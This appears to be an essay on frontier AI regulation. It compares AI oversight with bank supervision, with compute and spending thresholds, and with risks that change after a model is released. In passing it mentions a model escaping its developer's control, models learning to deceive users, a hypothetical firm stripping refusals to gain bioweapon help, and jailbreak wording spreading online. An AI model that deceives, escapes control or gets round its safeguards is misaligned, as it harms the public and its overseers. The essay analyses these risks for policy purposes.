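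With indicators this weak, AI inspectors would need freedom to investigate something that merely looked odd. Before 2000, the NRC's regional offices could add inspections wherever they perceived a problem, but the new process replaced those with extra inspections triggered by a rating. The change made the treatment of plants more consistent, but it left regions less able to act on a suspicion without a white finding, whereas bank examiners can routinely act on suspicion.

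## How bank supervision works and the case for applying it to AI

In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026), a law professor who once oversaw supervision at the Federal Reserve, explains why bank examiners need the freedom to act on a suspicion. Outsiders struggle to judge what a bank's assets are worth, and a bank can rapidly expand a line of business that was small a year ago. Officials also cannot directly measure the risk that a bank will fail, which is the risk they most want to limit. Their rules therefore use stand-ins, such as a minimum level of capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). Supervisors look for activities that comply with these rules but defeat their purpose. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty measuring the risk of a disaster.

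### A year at one large bank

US regulators assign dedicated teams of supervisors to the largest banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, the firms that own banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps examiners in the offices of the biggest national banks, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

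Suppose a large bank has been lending heavily to the owners of office buildings. Its supervisors begin the year by listing the risks they most want to examine, and they put these loans near the top. They spend most of their time reading the bank's daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on matters such as deposits, trading losses and late repayments. They also meet everyone from directors to loan specialists, and may ask a manager why she considered an unusual loan acceptable.

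In the spring, a few examiners spend several weeks on the office loans alone. They mainly want to know whether the bank has a sound way of controlling the risk, so they read its policies, interview staff and check a sample of loan files. If the files don't match the summaries managers have been receiving, the examiners examine more of the raw data. They may also ask several banks the same questions at once to see whether one is unusually careless.

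Suppose the examiners find that the bank is relying on property valuations made before prices fell. They can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a private criticism that the bank's management must address. The bank replies with a plan and a deadline, and the examiners later check whether the fix worked. Tarullo notes that most supervisory communications are not legally binding, but banks usually act on them.

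Supervisors also give the bank a confidential rating, known as CAMELS, from 1 (best) to 5. It covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can raise cash when it needs to) and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can prevent it from buying competitors.

If the bank does not fix the valuations, its supervisors can ask the board to sign an informal agreement. They can then issue a formal order, which a court can enforce. In 1966 Congress gave the agencies the power to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and in 1978 it added the power to impose fines. The agencies can also remove managers or, in the worst case, end the bank's deposit insurance. Having penalties short of ending insurance makes examiners' criticisms more credible.

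A new bank also needs approval before it opens. To get a charter, its founders must show that they have enough capital, a workable business plan and competent managers. The bank needs further permission for steps such as a merger or a new branch, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with its supervisors.

### Wills's argument for AI

Wills makes the case for supervising AI developers in four steps:

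1. Officials who regulate frontier AI face deep uncertainty, because the technology changes quickly, companies understand it better than governments do, and many of the gravest risks are still speculative.
2. Access to a company's internal information lets officials build the expertise they lack.
3. Discretion lets officials adjust their demands as they learn, without waiting for new rules.
4. Supervision combines access with discretion, so it suits frontier AI better than fixed rules do.

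Officials' uncertainty could be a reason to wait, and Wills argues that supervision is a way of waiting. Under it, the government learns about the industry and sets up early warnings, but holds off on rigid rules until it has evidence of serious danger.

A harder objection, suggested by Tarullo's account of banking, is that AI supervisors would have to decide for themselves how much risk the public should bear. Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, and a perfectly safe bank would hold only government debt and lend to nobody. Capital and liquidity rules now strike a balance between safety and lending, and Tarullo argues that supervisors should uphold it. AI has no comparable rules, so its supervisors would at least need a statute that named the outcomes to prevent, such as help with biological weapons or a model's escape from its developer's control.

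Even with access, supervisors depend on information that a company's staff have selected and summarized, and a team of 20 could not read the logs of a model with millions of users. Companies can also hire away the best officials by paying them more. Defenders of supervision reply that a company caught hiding something would face a more intrusive investigation, and that every other kind of regulator would see even less. A supervisor could concentrate on the evidence that the developer's own safety staff use, which might include the model's written reasoning, records of its actions inside the company, and tests on a version without its trained refusals. Wills particularly values learning about new capabilities and internal deployment before the public does.

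Supervisors become more attractive targets for spies as they gain access to more sensitive information. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post opposed to having supervisors for AI, quotes two Wharton School professors who recommend bank supervision as the model because banks are "too dynamic for one-time approval". The post replies that AI software is too sensitive to share with a government that cannot protect its secrets from China. Supervisors could reduce this risk by examining a model on the developer's premises instead of taking a copy. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that bank regulators will make more use of on-site reviews, limit how they send and store the most sensitive material, and tell banks about a data breach within 72 hours.

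Bank supervisors can use their discretion to respond to new technology without waiting for a new law. In May 2026, soon after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks so that the banks could concentrate on strengthening their systems, according to the Miami Herald's *Wall Street watchdogs pause some cyber exams after Mythos shock*. Wills concedes that supervisors with this discretion can also ease off for bad reasons, such as too much sympathy for the company, or make arbitrary demands that leave a company unsure how to comply. Published standards would reduce both dangers, but Tarullo warns that efforts to systematize supervisors' work may discourage them from using their judgement, which is the main reason for having them.

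A government shouldn't necessarily choose supervision, even if officials are uncertain and access and discretion would help them. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* treats supervision as a last resort, to be used only if the goal is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion and if supervision can achieve that goal. The California and New York laws are too new for anyone to be sure that lighter rules are inadequate. Wills still has good reasons to doubt lighter rules, because detailed rules go out of date and liability is poorly suited to harms that fall on a whole society.

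A developer could also give outside evaluators the access that bank examiners have without the authority to order changes. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier companies, citing bank supervision as a precedent. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as the company's own risk staff and could publish their findings with limited redactions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, reports that Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar, called the proposal fundamentally different from bank supervision. Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, she said, whereas the evaluators could only investigate and report. If a company also chose its evaluators and could ignore them, she said, they would look much like an internal compliance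 department. Publishing findings would still put some pressure on a company, and bank examiners can't do that. But the evaluators could not delay a launch, even if they found a serious danger beforehand.

### Dedicated teams and continuous attention

Some advocates of AI supervision want it to be dedicated and continuous, with the same officials following one developer all year. They argue that a company can prepare for a scheduled test or a standard form, but not easily for a supervisor who may ask about anything. They also argue that large developers, like large banks, are complicated enough that an official needs months to learn how one works, and that a developer's risks can change between scheduled inspections, especially when it uses a new model internally to help build the next one.

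Such close supervision is expensive, so its advocates reserve it for industries where a failure would do very great harm and the number of firms is small. Frontier AI plausibly meets both conditions, since only about three to six US companies are at the frontier. At the 2014 staffing level, the Federal Reserve needed 120 to 160 people to supervise the eight largest bank holding companies. Five AI developers would need 75 to 100 on the same basis. That is a modest number, although recruiting that many people with the right skills might be difficult. If cheaper training brought in many more companies, an agency could keep dedicated teams for the largest and inspect the others less often.

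The comparison is weaker on measurement, because bank supervisors have widely accepted measures of loss and liquidity and AI has no equivalent. Advocates argue that this lack strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules, and they are probably right about how officials should gather information. But the lack of measures favours the company when officials try to act on that information, because a supervisor who wants to delay a profitable product can cite little except professional judgement. In the most instructive recent bank failure, supervisors had found many of the problems but did not act forcefully on them.

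### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, as technology companies deposited the money they had raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Around 94% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

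The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor. Its staff had noticed many of the weaknesses:

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2021** | Poor preparation for a sudden loss of cash, including weak stress tests | Issued six criticisms, but still rated liquidity satisfactory |
| **May 2022** | Weak oversight by the board, weak risk management and weak internal audit | Issued three more criticisms |
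| **August 2022** | Management not good enough for a bank of that size | Lowered the bank's ratings and began work on an informal agreement |
| **November 2022** | Unreliable models of how rising interest rates would affect the bank | Issued a criticism and planned another downgrade |

Supervisors had still not finished the agreement or the last downgrade by 8 March 2023, sixteen months after the first criticisms in the table. That day, the bank disclosed a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and said it would raise new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the following morning, when California's regulator closed the bank.

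Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published its official review that April. He put the bank's own directors and managers first among the causes. He also concluded that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not made it act quickly enough on the problems they did find. He blamed weaker rules for banks of that size and a less assertive approach to supervision, both of which followed a 2018 law. Some staff said they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before drawing a conclusion. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory criticisms, about three times the average for similar banks.

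Tarullo observes that the failings at Silicon Valley Bank and the two other large banks that collapsed in spring 2023 lasted through both Republican and Democratic leadership of the agencies. He therefore doubts that more committed leaders would be enough to prevent another such failure. He also cautions against condemning all supervision based on three cases. The public hears about failures like that of Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 open criticisms when it collapsed, but rarely learns when a bank fixes its problems after an examiner's letter.

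This case is fairly good evidence for Wills's claim that access builds expertise, since examiners found serious faults more than a year before the run. It is weaker evidence for the claim about discretion. Supervisors could respond in proportion to the danger, but they chose a mild response at each stage. Each choice may have looked reasonable at the time, because the bank was profitable and strong action might have alarmed its depositors.

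### When nobody can clean up afterwards

The government was able to limit the damage from this mistake. On the Sunday after the bank closed, officials guaranteed all its deposits, including uninsured ones, and the Federal Reserve offered emergency loans to other banks. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion, and later recovered much of that from large banks through a special charge.

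No such rescue exists for some of the harms people fear from frontier AI. Officials cannot retrieve a stolen model once copies have spread, and compensation would not undo an epidemic. Many models also stay current for less than sixteen months, so a supervisor who moved as slowly as the Fed did with Silicon Valley Bank might still be negotiating over a dangerous model when its successor came out.

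An AI supervisor would therefore need to act on weaker evidence than a bank supervisor usually does, and accept more false alarms. A law could make this easier by attaching a deadline to every serious criticism. If the developer missed the deadline, a limit on the model's use would take effect unless a senior official gave written reasons for waiting. Officials would then have to justify delaying action instead of taking it. Supervisors would also need the power to halt an activity at once. Bank agencies already have a version of this power. They can issue a temporary order before a hearing ends if an unsafe practice threatens to make the bank insolvent.

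Automatic triggers would not be enough by themselves. Since 1991, US law has required supervisors to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank never crossed those levels before the run, because accounting rules let it leave most of the losses on its bonds out of its reported capital. An AI trigger tied to a test score would fail in the same way if the test missed the dangerous ability. For irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, requiring permission in advance would be safer than relying on a supervisor to notice the danger and intervene in time.

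### Narrower discretion since 2025

US bank regulators have recently given their examiners less discretion. In 2025 they stopped examining banks for reputational risk, the risk that bad publicity will drive customers away. This followed complaints that examiners had used it to press banks into dropping lawful customers. The Federal Reserve also announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by 30%. That November it changed its ratings so that a large holding company could have one deficient rating out of three and still count as well managed. Silicon Valley Bank's parent would have counted as well managed under that rule in August 2022, when its only deficient rating was for governance and controls.

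The OCC and the FDIC went further by defining an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many of their orders. They proposed the definition in October 2025 and issued the final rule on 27 August 2026, effective 2 November. To qualify, a practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation (Federal Register, 2026). It must also either have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be likely, if it continues, to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Some courts had used a broader test from 1966, which covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss.

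The rule also sets a standard for MRAs. Under the proposal, an examiner could issue one if a practice was imprudent and could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm under foreseeable conditions, or if the bank had broken a banking law. Examiners can still comment on lesser weaknesses, but only as observations. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes this as a higher bar for formal criticism that leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”*, 2026). Regulators have also made nearly 200 more banks eligible for an on-site examination every 18 months instead of every 12 (Law360, *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*).

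Supporters of the rule reasonably complain that too many criticisms concerned paperwork and procedures, and that examiners were making policy privately, one bank at a time, instead of through public rulemaking. The change has also brought some openness, since the OCC published its manual on MRAs for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). Opponents told the agencies that supervisors who step in only when harm is already likely will often be too late, and that the word "likely" excludes improbable but severe dangers. The agencies kept the word and declined to attach a percentage to it.

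Both sides can cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The agencies say it shows why examiners should concentrate on material financial risks, and supervisors did take until November 2022 to issue a criticism about interest rates. But in November 2021 they had already identified the problem that eventually caused the bank to fail, in criticisms of its stress tests and planning, which are procedural weaknesses of the kind the rule treats as less important. The agencies maintain that examiners can still act on a procedural weakness if it meets the new standard. But in 2021, with deposits pouring in and interest rates near zero, examiners would have had difficulty showing that serious harm was likely.

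An AI law that copied the new definition would do almost nothing to address catastrophic risk. A practice with a one in fifty chance of causing a disaster would not meet the definition's requirement that harm be likely, yet few people would want a developer to continue it. The definition also counts only harm to the bank's finances and to the insurance fund, while the main worry about AI is harm to outsiders. The 1966 wording would be a better starting point because it covers possible consequences, although drafters would have to change its references to shareholders and insurance funds to refer to the public.

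### From single firms to the whole system

Supervisors who study one company closely can miss a danger that several companies share. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks held similar mortgage investments, and each could look sound on its own. Regulators then paid more attention to macro-prudential risks, which threaten the whole financial system. They now use stress tests, in which large banks estimate their losses in the same hypothetical recession. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026) presents bank supervision historian Peter Conti-Brown's case for applying both supervision and stress tests to AI companies.

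*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) offers a more detailed design for overseeing models that developers use internally. Developers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearing house, which would pass the reports to expert groups with response plans ready. If one company discovered a trick that defeated its safeguards, the others could check their own models before anyone exploited it.

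The design also borrows from Basel III, the international standards that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Riskier models would need stronger safeguards, such as tighter network isolation or more independent testing. Mehta estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying its training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach into other systems. If connecting a model to many more systems raised its reach score from 0.1 to 0.5, the estimate would increase fivefold. Other measures cover how thoroughly outsiders have tested the model and how consistently it behaves under pressure. Controls would tighten across the industry when capabilities were rising unusually fast.

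Mehta presents these measures as estimates and, because no US agency has the authority to run the system, proposes a voluntary pilot. A particular concern is that the formula scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry. If every leading model became twice as autonomous in the same year, their scores would not change, even though the system is meant to detect this kind of shared build-up. Mehta partly covers this gap by also tracking benchmark results and dangerous-capability tests, which would have to provide the warning.

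## Regulating the company or the model

Bank supervisors judge how a whole company operates, while the FDA judges one drug at a time. A law on frontier AI could take either approach, and it has to choose between them twice. Its trigger determines who comes under the law, for example any company that trains a large enough model. Its substance is what those companies must then do. People often run the two together, as if a law that starts from models could impose duties only about models, but any combination is possible:

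| | Duties about a model | Duties about the company |
|---|---|---|
| **A model is the trigger** | Give the National Security Agency access to each frontier model | Screen staff for saboteurs, once the company has trained one very large model |
| **The company's size is the trigger** | Publish an up-to-date account of how each public model should behave | Appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board |

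The security agency's access comes from a bill by Senator Mark Warner, described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss the other three duties as possibilities, without endorsing them. Drug approval resembles the Warner bill, because a new molecule brings the company under the law and the trials test that molecule. Bank supervision is mostly closer to the chief risk officer duty.

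A law can also regulate particular uses of AI, as Montgomery recommended to the Senate in 2023. Texas legislators considered such a bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that helped decide matters such as loans, insurance and jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its wording could have covered a business that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. They also point out that if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will have little chance of noticing.

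### The case for starting from the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want a company's characteristics to determine whether regulation applies, and most of the company's duties to concern its activities as a whole. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could choose another or count only spending on computing power.

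Their main analogy contrasts banks with drug companies. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory usually stays as safe as it was, whatever the company does next. An AI model that a developer hosts for its customers resembles the bank's product. If engineers switch off a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, every customer has a more dangerous service the same day. The comparison with banks is weaker for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot alter the copies people have already downloaded.

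Some dangers do not belong to any one model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It might carelessly hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them meets a legal threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with some. Each might pass a safety test on its own, so a regulator that examined models one at a time could miss what the two could do together.

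Regulating the company also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and scaffold their models, which is why Carpenter and Ezell doubted that AI offers regulators an identifiable product. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company might report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it was training, storing or offering. It might also report any major decision likely to add substantial risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update. Officials would still have to decide how much risk was "substantial", but they could do so without settling where one model ends and the next begins.

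### How o1 exposed the compute trigger

Most American bills on frontier AI rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and a later version added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. No research showed that models became dangerous at that threshold. Supporters mostly defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

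Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the same month OpenAI introduced o1, a model it had trained to work through a problem before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for success. The model did better on many tasks when it had more time to think. Much of its ability therefore depended on the computing power OpenAI used when people ran the model, which a training threshold does not count. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that still beat many leading models at mathematics and at coding, which can help with cyberattacks.

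People disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Researchers at Microsoft estimated that o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, though that figure may be wrong. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model of that size would have needed about 170 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, roughly eleven times what Meta used for its Llama 3 models that year. A few months later, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding. Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek adopted the same approach.

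California's legislators fixed part of the problem a year later. *California SB 53* (2025) counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but not the computing a model uses for reasoning once it is in use. The law also leaves open some questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise, such as whether to count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that engineers restart from an earlier point. A company might also use a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient method, then train an equally capable successor below the threshold.

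Compute still has advantages. Caputo (2025) explains that the size of a training run roughly predicts what it will produce, so governments can concentrate on a few big companies. Caputo adds that this works less well as developers get more of their progress from sources other than larger training runs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one for now, partly because developers can estimate it fairly easily. They can usually estimate it before training starts, so a law can apply before a dangerous model exists.

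Annual spending is also a proxy. It identifies companies that can afford to work at the frontier, but does not directly measure how dangerous their models are. Accountants could argue over which salaries and data purchases count as AI research. But it is easier for a company to keep one model just under 10²⁶ operations than to compete with the leading developers on a total research budget below $1 billion. The spending trigger is weakest when a company can build something dangerous without keeping up with the leaders.

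### Objections and replies

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a spending trigger could miss developers that build capable models on small budgets. If the ability to help make a biological weapon spread to models well behind the frontier, many small companies might have such models. Legislators could write a separate regime for those companies while there were few of them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the number would stay small. They mainly reply that the leading developers would still create risks of their own and would still need oversight. They also recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. California's legislature took a similar view in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need to pass another law.

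Copied models make this problem worse. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one and gets similar abilities for much less money. An earlier New York State Senate text of the state's RAISE Act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, and JD Supra reports a minimum computing cost of $5 million for such copies. The amended act has no such clause. A company-level law can still require the original developer to watch for large-scale copying, but it cannot impose safety duties on a copier that falls below the law's threshold.

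A company-level law can regulate an open-weight developer's decision to publish a model, but it cannot cover everyone who later downloads it. Regulators would have nearly as much trouble finding those people under a model-level law. Foreign developers are also hard to regulate. The EU applies its rules to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and most companies from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Officials therefore have someone to contact and can threaten to restrict the company's access to the market. They have much less power over a foreign laboratory that posts its weights online and has no sales or staff in Europe. A spending trigger adds a practical problem because officials would have to establish what a private company abroad had spent.

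Restructuring is easier to deal with. A developer could divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spent $1 billion, but courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic. Under banking law, for instance, regulators consider who ultimately controls a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect attempts at evasion to be conspicuous because so few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier. SB 53 already combines the revenue of companies under common control. Its treatment of computing power is less clear, because the test is how much "the person" used to train the model. New York defines a person to include a group acting in concert, which would make it harder for sister companies to share a training run and each stay below the threshold.

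The remaining objection is that a company's risk officer, published safety plan and well-screened staff do not settle whether it may release a particular model. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. In August, ARI (2026) added that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria.

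The lack of a release standard is a good objection to a law with only company-level duties, but not to a company-level trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for anything from public reporting to oversight as intensive as the NRC's. A legislature could use a billion-dollar trigger to decide which developers to cover, then require them to get permission before releasing a model. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the trigger is a model, but the developer does not need approval before release. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market since 2 August 2026.

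### The triggers in law and in proposals

No law yet uses spending alone. The main laws and proposals either rely on compute or combine it with a measure of the company's size:

| Law or proposal | Trigger | What the duties concern |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; further duties if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | The company's safety framework, and a report on each new model |
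| **New York's RAISE Act, as amended** | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much the same, plus a filing that identifies the developer and its owners |
| **EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk** | A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations, or one that the Commission designates | Testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting incidents and securing it |
| **Great American AI Act (draft)** | More than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $50 million; further duties for large developers | Much the same as California's, plus independent audits of large developers |
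| **Anthropic's framework** | More than 10²⁵ operations, and either AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion a year | Reports on the company's overall risk and on each major model, plus outside evaluation |
| **Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample** | Research spending above $1 billion a year | Left open |

New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A large developer will then need a current disclosure statement on file before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the developer must provide names, addresses, owners and contacts but no evidence of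 safety. Illinois legislators have passed a similar bill, and ARI counted three states with such laws by August.

In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft sets a minimum revenue for every developer it covers, whereas the state laws use revenue only to distinguish large developers from the others they cover. Anthropic (2026) published its proposal the same month and would be subject to the duties it recommends. OpenAI also released a blueprint that month, but Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that it leaves its thresholds largely undefined.

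A company with investors but no customers can meet a spending threshold while falling below a revenue threshold. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion a year, trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, uses it only internally and sells nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover the laboratory, as would Anthropic's. Under SB 53, it would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but would not need a safety framework or have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The federal draft would not treat it as a frontier developer. New York's original act would have covered it because the act defined large developers by their total spending on computing. The amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

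Legislators chose revenue mainly to spare start-ups. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 for this reason. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made in response to the bill's opponents. But a revenue test also spares low-revenue start-ups that have billions from investors and don't need protection from the cost of compliance. A spending test, or Anthropic's test of either revenue or spending, better separates these companies from start-ups with small budgets.

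Fixed numbers also go out of date. The EU's threshold reflects the technology of 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to raising it. Passing the threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can rebut by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that safeguards make a highly capable model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California will review its definitions every year from 2027. The reviewers must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check.

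Anthropic suggests that governments might later adopt a threshold based on what models can do, since dangerous abilities may become cheaper to produce. Such a threshold would fit the law's purpose better than one based on compute or spending. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. A law could reduce this problem by using compute or spending to decide which companies must test their models, and the test results to decide which companies face stricter duties.

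### A small firm and an open-weight model

Suppose a firm with twelve employees and $3 million in revenue downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The firm removes the model's trained refusals and fine-tunes it on virology data. The fine-tuning takes another 10²² operations, one twenty-thousandth of the original training, and might cost about $20,000 in rented computing time. The modified model can give expert help with a dangerous virus to an amateur.

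SB 53 does not cover the firm, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, and this firm used far fewer. The altered model may still count as a frontier model, because the law includes the original training run in the model's total. New York defines a frontier developer in the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models fall outside the state's act. If the altered model caused a disaster, the original developer might have to report it, although that developer would know little about what had happened. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memorandum from the governor that lets a developer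 describe the limits of its knowledge in such a report.

The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. To reach that threshold, the firm would have had to use about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 7,000 times as many as it did. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as an advantage because it spares most businesses that adapt models. But the one-third figure is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and adding an ability to help with biological weapons arguably does. Officials could therefore try to hold the firm responsible, but probably only after learning what it had done.

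The proposals would not cover the firm either. Its revenue is below the federal draft's minimum, and its revenue and spending are below the thresholds in Anthropic's framework. It spends a tiny fraction of Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. Even New York's original clause on copies would not have covered it, because the firm altered an existing model rather than distilling a new one.

A legislature could close the gap with a rule that applied to developers of any size whose models clearly had certain dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a rule might be reasonable but urge caution while experts still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to detect them. The rule would also be very hard to enforce in advance, since a $20,000 training run looks like thousands of ordinary ones. Criminal law can punish people who make or use biological weapons, and the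 threat of punishment may deter some firms from developing a model with dangerous abilities.

The original developer is much easier to find, and it controls the model until it publishes the weights. A law could require the developer to try the same cheap fine-tuning before release and withhold the weights if the result was too dangerous. Imposing this duty would matter more than whether the law identified the developer by its spending or by the size of its model.

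## Risks that change after a model is released

An AI model can become more dangerous without anyone altering its weights, even if it never leaves its developer's computers. Its capabilities in use also depend on the software around it, the systems it can reach, how long it runs, and what people have learned about getting past its safeguards. A regulator that approved only the weights would not assess these other factors.

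### While the weights stay fixed

Suppose a developer tests a model carefully, releases it as a chat service in January and never retrains it. Over the following year, customers will probably build better scaffolding for it. ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into simple puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal, gives an idea of how much better scaffolding can matter.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffolding, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with scaffolding that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard scaffolding and 100% with scaffolding adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets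 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* by Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI. The new version scored 7.6 points higher than the old one with the standard scaffolding, while changing the scaffolding added about 37 points to the old version's score and 30 to the new one's.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the September result to the scaffolding ("harness"). That overstates the case a little, because GPT-6 Astra also set a record with the standard scaffolding. But an official who had seen only the standard score would have badly underestimated what the model could do. The games are harmless, and the gap between the two scores might be larger or smaller for hacking or biology.

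Tools and access determine how much harm a model can do with an ability it already has. A model that can only describe how to break into a computer system is less dangerous than one that can connect to it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company rated Astra Critical, its highest level of cybersecurity risk, because "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A customer could supply those tools months after the model is released.

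Users can also have a model reason for longer. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its standard score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost of the whole test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. A regulator therefore can't assume that cost will deter people from using a model's most capable setting. With the adapted scaffolding, the model scored at least 98% at every setting from medium to maximum, so the gains from scaffolding and longer reasoning can't be added together.

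Testing before release can miss a weakness that appears once many more people try to misuse the model. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 100,000 attempts to get past it. Testers who make 10,000 attempts have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If the public makes a million attempts a day, about ten will succeed daily. Drug trials miss rare side effects for the same reason, but those side effects stay rare as more people take the drug, while an AI safeguard can begin to fail much more often. Once somebody finds wording that defeats it, they can post it online, and thousands of people may then succeed on their first attempt.

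### When somebody retrains the model

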